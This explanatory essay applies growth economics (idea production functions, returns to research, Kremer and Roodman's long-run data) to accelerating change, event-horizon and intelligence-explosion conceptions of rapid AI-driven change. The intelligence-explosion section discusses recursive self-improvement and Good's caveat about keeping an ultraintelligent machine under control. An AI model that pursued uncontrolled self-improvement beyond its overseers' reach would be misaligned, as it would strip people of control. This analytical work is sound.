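# Which conception of rapid AI-driven change does growth economics support?

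## What growth economists mean by growth, ideas and acceleration

Economic growth is the increase over time in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. Growth economics tries to explain why people in rich countries produce many times what their great-grandparents did, what sets the pace of growth, and whether that pace can change. Forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world quickly are largely forecasts about that pace, and many people who try to make them precise borrow the field's vocabulary and its equations, which are fewer and simpler than many people expect.

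### Growth rates and productivity

Economists measure growth in per cent per year, and small percentages compound. Income per person in the United States has grown at around 2% a year for 150 years, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), which multiplies income roughly twentyfold. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, a shortcut called the rule of 70. At 2% a year, an economy doubles in about 35 years and grows by 22% in a decade. At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years (the shortcut gives 2.3 because it is less accurate at high rates) and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade.

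The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30% a year, about ten times the rate typical of today's richest economies. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) applies the term to a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes recoveries from a collapse. Explosive growth in this sense is a rate that an economy could sustain for decades without accelerating. Some writers instead use the phrase for growth that keeps accelerating.

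An economy can produce more by using more workers and machines, or by getting more out of the ones it has. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the second. Statisticians build an index of output and an index that combines labour and capital according to their shares of total cost, then divide the first by the second. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports preliminary figures for private business outside farming in 2025. Output rose 2.6%, capital input 2.7% and labour input 1.1%. Combined input rose 1.7%, which leaves TFP growth of 0.8% after rounding. TFP grew by an average of 0.9% a year from 1987 to 2025, and at that rate it would take nearly 80 years to double.

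Economists usually use TFP as a proxy for technology, but it is a residual, so it also includes efficiency improvements, economies of scale and the movement of workers and capital between uses. Fast TFP growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean fast invention. Jones points out that TFP in Italy and Spain fell for two decades. This was probably because labour and capital moved into worse uses, rather than because either country lost technical knowledge. In the United States, allocation improved as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined and more people found work that suited their talents. One estimate that Jones cites puts the gain at 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between 1960 and 2010.

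### Why ideas differ from machines

Machines are an accumulable input, which means an economy can get more of them by investing part of its output, but so far it cannot get more human labour this way. Robert Solow showed in the 1950s that when the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less than the one before. Investment alone therefore cannot keep income per person growing for ever, so something else has to improve.

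*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) bases its explanation of growth on the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that many people can use the same idea at once. Most inputs are rival, so one person's use excludes another's. A worker's skill at arithmetic is rival because she cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design is nonrival because any number of factories can follow it at the same time, and copying it costs very little compared with creating it.

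Romer's example is a maker of computer disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to produce 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also doubled the engineering time, the 20,000 hours might have yielded a 30-megabyte drive. Doubling every input would then have tripled the total storage produced, because the firm would make twice as many drives, each holding 50% more.

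Let A stand for the stock of ideas, X for all the rival inputs, and F(A, X) for the output they produce. Copying the factory doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If a larger stock of ideas raises output, F(2A, 2X) exceeds 2F(A, X). Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it follows from nonrivalry with hardly any further assumptions.

A new computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the first spreadsheet program made every office worker with a computer more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains why this makes lasting growth possible. When more workers make more cars, the number of cars per worker stays the same, but when more researchers produce more ideas, everybody can use all of them.

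### How research effort turns into technology

The idea production function is the equation for how fast new ideas arrive:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers. The constant δ sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ reflects how much researchers repeat each other's work. If λ is one, there is no duplication, and doubling the number of researchers working at once doubles the rate of progress. If λ is one half, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

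The exponent β measures diminishing returns, and its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If β is zero, a fixed research effort improves technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced technology already is. If β is one, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same effort produces, and if β is three, each doubling cuts it to an eighth. If β is between zero and one, past discoveries help researchers add more in absolute terms each year, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate from falling.

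In Romer's own equation, λ is one and β is zero, so a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth forever. Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made this assumption partly for mathematical convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that opportunities for research were running out.

Under this assumption, growth is proportional to research effort, so doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate, and a research workforce that keeps expanding should keep raising it. Jones (1995) argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, because research effort had grown enormously while productivity growth had stayed roughly level. He proposed letting β be greater than zero, and later industry-by-industry measurements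 of β have mostly supported this.

That small change makes the model's long-run behaviour very different. Suppose that technology is growing at 2% a year, β is one, and research effort stays constant. After 50 years, technology has doubled and growth has fallen to 1%. After 150 years, growth is 0.5%. Technology keeps improving by the same absolute amount each year, but that amount is a shrinking fraction of a growing total. Growth fades faster with a higher β. If β is three, growth falls from 2% to 1% in about 17 years.

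Steady growth therefore requires research effort to keep rising, and the growth-rate equation shows how fast. For the left side to stay constant, R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. The growth rate of R^λ is λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the growth rate of A^β is β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives the balanced-growth formula:

growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of research effort ÷ β

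If λ is one, β is three and research effort grows at 3% a year, technology grows at 1% a year. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this example, r is one third.

In the long run, human research effort can grow only as fast as the population, since the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%. The formula therefore ties the long-run growth of living standards to population growth. Many readers find that hard to believe, and economists still argue about it. The link certainly does not hold for individual countries, because ideas cross borders. Luxembourg's living standards, for example, depend mainly on foreign inventions. The relevant population is that of all the countries doing research at the frontier. In Jones's 2021 account, better education does not remove the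 limit either. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, then twenty years of schooling for everyone raises research effort a great deal, but only once. The quality of researchers would have to keep growing exponentially to substitute for growth in their numbers, and people do not live long enough to spend ever more years in school.

One-off gains of this kind can still raise growth for a long time. Jones calculates how slowly growth returns to its long-run rate after a disturbance. If the long-run rate is 1% and current growth is 2%, closing half the gap takes 14 years when β is 3, 41 years when it is 1, and 203 years when it is 0.2. His rough accounting suggests that the United States has been in such a transition since 1950. Population growth explains only about 0.3 points of the 2% annual growth in income per person. Most of the rest came from sources that cannot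 keep rising forever: education (0.5 points), the share of people in research (about 0.7), employment, and better use of talent.

All this assumes that β is constant, which it may not be. Jones compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins alternate with poor ones and the total supply may be finite. A constant β is a convenient summary of past experience, but it becomes less reliable the further one extrapolates.

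### Exponential, superexponential and singular growth

With constant research effort, the idea production function simplifies to dA/dt = kA^p, where k is a constant and p = 1 − β. The exponent p determines the shape of the curve, and the shapes are easiest to tell apart by how long each successive doubling takes. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take 20 years.

| p | First, second and third doublings | When A would reach infinity | Shape |
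|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 40 and 80 years | Never | Straight line |
| 1 | 20, 20 and 20 years | Never | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 20, 18.7 and 17.4 years | After about 300 years | Hyperbolic |
| 2 | 20, 10 and 5 years | After 40 years | Hyperbolic |

When p equals one, the percentage growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is below one, the growth rate falls as A rises. If p is above one, the growth rate rises with A, and growth is superexponential. Doubling times then shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, just as 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on never adds up to more than 40. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls any growth of this kind singular, after the mathematical singularity at which the curve turns vertical. Hyperbolic growth, which this equation produces when p is above one, is the most common example.

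A hyperbola can fit one stretch of history without implying that anything real will become infinite. It must stop fitting before the date at which it turns vertical, much as an exponential curve describes the early spread of bacteria well but fails once the food runs out.

Superexponential growth need not lead to a singularity. The two always go together in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, but Ord shows that this is a special feature of that equation. If a general function f(A) replaces kA^p, each small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time A needs to grow without limit is the integral of 1/f(A). Growth is singular only if that integral is finite, as it is for f(A) = A². For f(A) = A log A, the growth rate still rises forever and A eventually passes every exponential curve, but the integral is infinite, so A stays finite at every date. Ord also gives a simpler example. Growth of 10% in one month,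 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is superexponential, but it would never produce a singularity if the pattern continued. A run of rising growth rates is therefore poor evidence that a singularity lies ahead.

Since p equals 1 − β, any β above zero puts p below one, and constant research effort then cannot sustain even exponential growth. Acceleration has to come from increases in research effort, R. If better technology raises R, and the larger R improves technology further, the effective exponent on A rises. It exceeds one only if this feedback is strong enough to outweigh β.

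### How easily one input replaces another

Research and production both combine many inputs, so the effect of making one input abundant depends heavily on how easily it can replace the others. Romer mentions trucks and trains as close substitutes, and computers and communications networks as complements, which make each other more useful. The elasticity of substitution measures this difference as the percentage by which firms change the ratio in which they use two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one, in which case the scarce input limits output.

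Take an economy that produces with computers, C, and networks, N, and suppose for illustration that the elasticity between them is one half. A standard production function with that property is

output = 2 ÷ (1/C + 1/N)

One unit each of computers (C) and network (N) produces an output of 1. With a hundred times as many computers, output rises to 1.98, and with a million times as many it is still just below 2. If the elasticity were one, for which the matching formula is the square root of C × N, a hundredfold increase in computers would raise output tenfold, and further increases would keep raising it without limit. With an elasticity of two, the same hundredfold increase would raise output about thirtyfold. In the complementary case, output can exceed 2 only if the network also grows. A second unit of N raises the limit to 4.

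## Three conceptions of rapid AI-driven change

Most forecasts of very rapid change from AI began outside economics, among computer scientists, inventors and science-fiction writers, many of whom called the change a "technological singularity". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature, with three main groupings: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and an explosion of machine intelligence. His list also included infinite progress, but he knew of few people, if any, who thought it plausible.

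The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had distinguished the same three schools in a blog post and given each a modest core claim and a strong claim. He argued that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict.

### Accelerating change

The best-known advocate of accelerating change is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that people underestimate the future because they expect the coming decades to bring about as much change as the last few did. Engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next, so progress speeds up. Technologies that become cheaper and more useful also attract more investment, which speeds it up again. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and concluded that the computing speed a dollar could buy had doubled every three years from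 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He thought that technical progress as a whole doubled its pace each decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (Smooth compounding gives nearer 15,000. Kurzweil seems to have applied each decade's doubled rate to the whole decade.)

In Yudkowsky's version, the core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so it was faster 500 years ago than 5,000 years ago, and is faster still today. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which let forecasters date future technologies fairly precisely. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 of computing would match one human brain around 2023 and all human brains together around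 2049.

The argument runs as follows:

1. People use existing technology to develop better technology.
2. Each improvement therefore speeds up later ones, and better technology also attracts more resources.
3. When one technical approach reaches its limits, another takes over and keeps progress on course.
4. What is true of computing is true of technology and the economy as a whole.
5. Therefore technological and economic change will keep accelerating along a smooth curve.

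The core claim needs only the first two premises, but the "therefore" in the second is already doubtful, because discoveries also use up the easiest opportunities, the effect that β measures. Kurzweil's appendix makes his own assumption explicit. Knowledge, W, grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by the resources devoted to computing, N, and computing power is itself proportional to knowledge. With c as a constant, this gives

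dW/dt = c N W

If N is constant, knowledge grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of knowledge, a pattern Kurzweil calls double-exponential growth. The equation has the same form as Romer's, with N as research effort, so it is open to Jones's objection. For any β above zero, exponentially growing resources eventually produce only ordinary exponential growth.

Despite the title of his book, Kurzweil did not expect a mathematical singularity. He considered hyperbolic growth in the appendix but rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matched the trends he had collected. One of his alternatives adds a W log W term to the growth of knowledge, which makes it almost the same as Ord's example of superexponential growth that never reaches a singularity.

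### The event horizon

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the technological singularity. In a 1983 essay quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and wrote that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he thought this intelligence might come from computers, networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He believed science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, when they tried to work out in detail what technology would do and ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

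Yudkowsky calls this school the Event Horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. Its core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future cannot be predicted at all. He illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's moves, a person would have to play chess at its level.

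The argument runs as follows:

1. Human minds have produced all social and technological progress so far, and forecasters rely on experience of that progress.
2. Technology will create minds smarter than any human.
3. Those minds will largely determine what happens next.
4. Nobody can predict the choices of a mind smarter than their own.
5. Therefore nobody today can predict anything about the world after such minds arrive.

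Premise 4 is plausible for individual chess moves, but the conclusion is much broader. A spectator who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can still guess who will win. Vinge did not hold the strong claim consistently. His 1993 essay includes guesses about the world after the transition, and Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described that world as "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before. "Less knowable" is a matter of degree, so it allows some forecasts.

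### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

The third conception goes back to a paragraph that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965, which Yudkowsky (2013) takes as the starting point of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

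Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans still do most of the work or where the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is one possible result.

Yudkowsky's core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. His strong claim, which he calls "FOOM", is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and would produce minds far more powerful than human ones before reaching physical limits.

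The argument runs as follows:

1. People will build a machine that is better than any human at every intellectual task.
2. Designing such machines is an intellectual task.
3. The machine can therefore design a better one than humans could, and its successors can do the same.
4. Each gain in intelligence makes a further gain possible that is at least as large.
5. Each round takes little time, and physical limits leave room for many rounds.
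6. Therefore machine intelligence will quickly rise far above the human level.

Good states the first three premises. He omits the fourth, but writes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers calls a version of the fourth premise the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis could be false even if machines do design their successors. Yudkowsky considers a world in which improvement rises only with the logarithm of the work invested, so that 1,000 units of work might yield 6.908 units of improvement. Reinvesting the improvement raises the total to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

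The speed of each round matters separately, as Yudkowsky shows with the first nuclear reactor. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the equivalent of that delay is the generation time, meaning the time between one AI system and the improved system it helps to build.

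### Why the strong claims conflict

Suppose that AI surpasses human intelligence when the computing power a dollar buys is doubling every year. A believer in smooth curves would predict that a dollar will buy about a thousand times as much ten years later. A believer in the intelligence explosion would predict far more, because minds running at electronic speed should not need a year for each doubling. A believer in the strong event horizon would have to reject both predictions, because they are about what smarter minds will achieve. Yudkowsky's own example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099.

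The conflict begins only when such minds arrive. Vinge predicted when they would arrive largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he could have refused to predict anything after that without contradicting himself. The core claims are even easier to combine. Technology may have sped up for centuries, AI may speed it up further by improving itself, and the result may be very strange.

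Writers often move between the conceptions without saying so. Vinge's 1993 essay also describes a runaway in which superhuman minds create still smarter ones on ever shorter timescales. Kurzweil imagined super-intelligent scientists redesigning their own minds, and he also used the event-horizon metaphor. But in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he insisted that seeing past the horizon is difficult rather than impossible, and that the idea does not involve infinity. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He then remarked that things were so far "much less weird" than one might expect, although strangeness is the core of the event-horizon view in Yudkowsky's scheme.

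Someone who predicts a singularity may therefore mean any of these things. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, AI alignment researchers now seldom use the word.

### What growth economics can test

Testing any of these claims requires choosing what to measure. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so the shape of its curve depends partly on which scale one chooses. Growth economists measure technology by what it lets people produce, which gives doublings and growth rates a definite meaning. The table states the claims in those terms.

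| Conception | Core claim as a test | Strong claim as a test | What would refute the strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Growth is faster now than centuries ago | The growth rate rises smoothly with the level of technology | Growth stays level, slows or jumps abruptly as technology advances |
| Event horizon | Models based on past data predict less well after superhuman AI arrives | Earlier forecasts lose all content once it arrives | Some earlier forecasts still do clearly better than guesses |
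| Intelligence explosion | AI that helps with AI research speeds up AI progress | Returns to research effort exceed one once AI does the research | Each doubling of AI capability takes longer than the last, with hardware fixed |

Both hyperbolic and double-exponential growth pass the strong test of accelerating change, but the growth rate rises faster under hyperbolic growth. In the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = kA², the growth rate doubles whenever technology doubles. On Ord's double-exponential curve, the growth rate doubles only when technology reaches the square of its former level.

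Under the event horizon conception, a forecast loses all content when nothing known about the economy beforehand narrows the range of possible outcomes. This is hard to test because the decisive evidence arrives only after the event.

The test for an intelligence explosion comes from the idea production function. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort R rises in proportion to software efficiency A. This changes the exponent on A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. The new exponent is above one when λ exceeds β, which means that r exceeds one. Economists can therefore try to test premise 4 of the explosion argument by estimating r. The model measures how much work AI can do rather than how clever it is, so Ord says it really describes a "labour explosion". He treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

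### Four hard cases

If output grows by 2% a year forever, it rises about sevenfold each century. Such growth is smooth, exponential and easy to extrapolate, so it fits the wording of Yudkowsky's strong claim about accelerating change. It would still refute Kurzweil's 2001 claim that the economy's underlying growth would continue at a double-exponential rate. The stricter test, a rising percentage rate, is more useful because 150 years of steady American growth would otherwise already confirm accelerating change without AI. If superhuman AI arrived and growth stayed at 2%, extrapolating past growth would have predicted output correctly, so the strong event-horizon claim would be false, at least for output. An intelligence explosion could still have happened, but with very little effect on the economy.

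If annual growth jumped once to 10% and stayed there, output would double roughly every seven years. The jump would break the smooth curve that accelerating change requires. It also wouldn't be evidence of an intelligence explosion, because faster growth in research effort could explain it. Even with r at one third, technology grows at 10% a year if firms expand their AI research workforce by 30% a year. Yudkowsky (2013) calls a similar outcome, a gradual move to a higher growth rate, "intelligence combustion". Forecasts that extended the old trend would be wrong, which supports the core event-horizon claim. The strong claim would fail if an earlier model had predicted the new rate for the right reasons.

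AI progress might also explode while gross domestic product (GDP), an economy's total output, does not. This could happen if production needs inputs that AI cannot easily replace, such as the networks that limit output however many computers an economy has. That outcome would confirm the intelligence explosion, which is a claim about machine intelligence, but refute the fourth premise of accelerating change, that the whole economy follows computing. GDP might stay predictable even while science and military technology became impossible to forecast, so the event-horizon claim would need separate tests for GDP, science and military technology.

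The reverse case is explosive growth from robots that do not improve themselves. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers become cheap enough to replace human workers. Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. Output grows by 4.3% a year before machines replace labour and by 45% a year afterwards, because the economy can build workers as fast as it needs them, and they keep getting cheaper. That is well above the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but the rate is constant and no machine designs a smarter one. Yudkowsky cites this model to show that an economic speed-up and an intelligence explosion are different theses. If the model proved right, it would also count against the strong event-horizon claim, since Hanson obtained the result from a standard growth model.

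Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, once machines take over one percentage point of labour's 25% share of output, the growth rate rises without end. The feedback comes from production rather than research, so accelerating GDP would not show that AI was improving itself.

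## Does the long history of growth show acceleration?

Growth is far faster now than it was for most of human history, and the core claim of accelerating change requires only that. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) assembled estimates of world output going back a million years. In his figures, the first doubling after 10,000 BC took about 6,000 years, the doubling that ended in 1500 took about 450, and the one that ended in 2019 took 19. The strong claim is harder to support because it requires the growth rate to rise smoothly with the level of technology, and to keep doing so.

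### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) explains the acceleration by combining two old ideas. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that people in poor societies have more surviving children when they have more to eat, so a better plough eventually produces a larger population rather than a richer one. The second is that a larger population contains more inventors, because each person has the same small chance of discovering something useful. Ideas are nonrival, so everyone can use each discovery. Better technology therefore supports a larger population, which then improves technology faster.

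With a fixed amount of land, doubling the population less than doubles output. In Kremer's model, output is A P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is below one, so income per person is A P^(α−1). If population always adjusts to return income to subsistence, P rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). A generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, is one third. At one third, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, and population grows three times as fast as technology. In the simplest version of the model, technology grows at a rate gP, where g is research productivity per person. Population then grows at 3gP, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

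Population growth can still accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. If we replace gP with the idea production function and treat P as research effort, the growth rate of population becomes proportional to P^(λ − β/3). This rate rises with population as long as λ exceeds β/3, so r, the returns to research effort, only has to exceed one third. An intelligence explosion needs an r above one because doubling technology would only double research effort, whereas in the Malthusian world it multiplied the number of potential inventors by eight.

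To test the prediction, Kremer used population estimates from one million BC to 1990, most of them from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In these estimates, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500 and 5.3 billion in 1990. He regressed the growth rate in each of 37 periods on population at the start of the period. Each extra billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points of additional annual growth (standard error 0.03). The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he estimated the exponent on population instead of fixing it at one, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4.

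The 92% overstates how well the theory fits the data. Population growth was minute until recently, so even large proportional errors in the early rates barely reduce the figure. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, population grew by 0.07% a year from a base of 7 million, nearly twenty times the rate on the fitted line. The line also gives growth of 4% a year for the 2019 population of 7.6 billion, when the actual rate was about 1%.

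### Regions that lost contact

Many other things rose along with population, so a correlation over time cannot isolate population's effect. Kremer's second test gives better evidence about cause. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If they all started with similar technology and a similar number of people per square kilometre, the larger regions would have had more inventors and should have pulled ahead. The table shows where each region stood in about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

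| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.07 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers who used boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither of these weapons and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance that all five regions would fall into this order would be 1 in 120.

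Another possible explanation, besides chance, is that a larger landmass offers more species to domesticate. Five cases are too few to separate that advantage from the effect of having more inventors. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer also has to assume that each extra billion people adds about 3.4 percentage points to annual growth, more than six times his regression estimate. Even then, the model gives the Americas only about a sixth of their actual density. The comparison is decent evidence that small, isolated populations innovate slowly, but it is little help in estimating the exact exponent.

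### One curve for twelve thousand years

Roodman, then an economist at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied a similar equation to world output, which he considers a better indicator than population of the capacity to innovate:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero, in which case the exponent p used earlier equals 1 + B. Roodman added random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, that affect the later path of output. His preferred estimate of B, from data for 10,000 BC to 2019, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

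Since 2^0.55 is about 1.46, each doubling of output raises the growth rate about 1.46-fold, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next three take 68, 47 and 32 years, and the whole infinite series would take about 315 years.

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses a toy economy to show why growth might speed up in this way. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the rival inputs (labour, capital and skills) doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed the same, output would only have doubled each time.

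In the median simulation from 2019 onwards, output reaches infinity in 2047. Under the fitted model, the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman calls this an "explosion", which is a different use of the word from the threshold of 30% annual growth that the fitted curve passes six or seven years earlier. He does not think infinite output is possible, and regards the result as a sign that the model is being applied outside the range in which it works.

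The date at which output becomes infinite depends as much on the current growth rate as on B. In this equation, the time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate. At the level of output reached in 2019, the fitted curve gives growth of about 7% a year, which leaves about 25 years. The world economy was actually growing at about 3%, which would leave about 60 years.

### Where the curve fails

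That gap between 7% and 3% is one of several. The table compares actual average growth in each period of Roodman's data with the growth rate on his fitted curve at the period's starting level of output.

| Period | Annual growth on the curve | Actual annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1870 to 1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
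| 2010 to 2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

Roodman looked for such failures by fitting the model only to data before a given date and then simulating what came next. When he used data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier surge. Output since 1990 has been low relative to the predictions. In the version fitted to all the data, output's percentile within the range of predictions falls steadily from 1960 onwards. If the model were right, its errors would be random, but they come in runs, and a statistical test rejects randomness. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past.

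The recent shortfall is the more serious problem for the strong claim. World output rose 65-fold between 1870 and 2019, which on the fitted curve should have made growth ten times as fast. But growth only rose from 2.1% a year before the First World War to 3.6% in the 2010s, and part of that came from poorer countries catching up.

The richest countries show even less acceleration. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and Roodman gets an average of 1.7% since 1820. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, but growth did not show the lasting rise that a smooth curve with any substantial B should have produced.

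### Steps instead of a curve

Growth may instead have sped up in steps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modeled world output since two million BC as a combination of three exponential processes, each eventually overtaking the one before. The hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy, once fully established, every 6.3 years. The model missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. Some of that advantage comes from the model's flexibility, since it has eight adjustable numbers for 54 data points and a simple hyperbola has three.

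Each of these modes was more than a hundred times as fast as the last. Hanson wrote that if the next one followed this pattern, the economy would double about every two weeks. The pattern consists of only three transitions, the first from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting. The model's record since then is poor. It projected that the industrial mode would overtake the farming mode in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year by then, well above actual growth. The same method suggested that the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when he revised the paper in 2000.

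If growth came in steps, the growth rate would stay level for long periods and then jump, which would refute the strong claim of accelerating change. It would not rule out a singularity because, as Roodman points out, a series of ever faster growth modes would also end in one.

### How much weight the early data can bear

Choosing between the curve and the steps depends on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Before 200 BC, population estimates rest on archaeology and on guesses about how many people a given way of life could feed. Roodman adopts error ranges of 5% either way for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Sources often agree, but largely because researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures. Independent estimates can differ enormously. Kremer's appendix includes a series by the ecologist Edward Deevey that puts the population in 4000 BC at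 86.5 million, while McEvedy and Jones put it at 7 million. In Deevey's series, growth slowed to a sixth of its earlier rate after that date.

Early output figures are even less reliable. Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and fills most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population. Until about 1500, his output series is therefore mostly the population series multiplied by a number that hardly changes. Because of this assumption, world income per person falls slightly in his series during the Black Death, although historians think that the survivors in Europe became richer. To check the effect of errors, he shifted all the early figures up or down together, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But that check does not cover cases where the figure for one millennium is too high and the next too low.

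The researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed this literature in 2020 and argued that the data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up before the industrial revolution. He rejected the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to output, and thought that Kremer's main regression showed only that population growth had increased at some point. He also pointed to radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions. He considered Hanson's steps the neatest alternative to the hyperbola, but thought it more likely that growth in each era was irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling.

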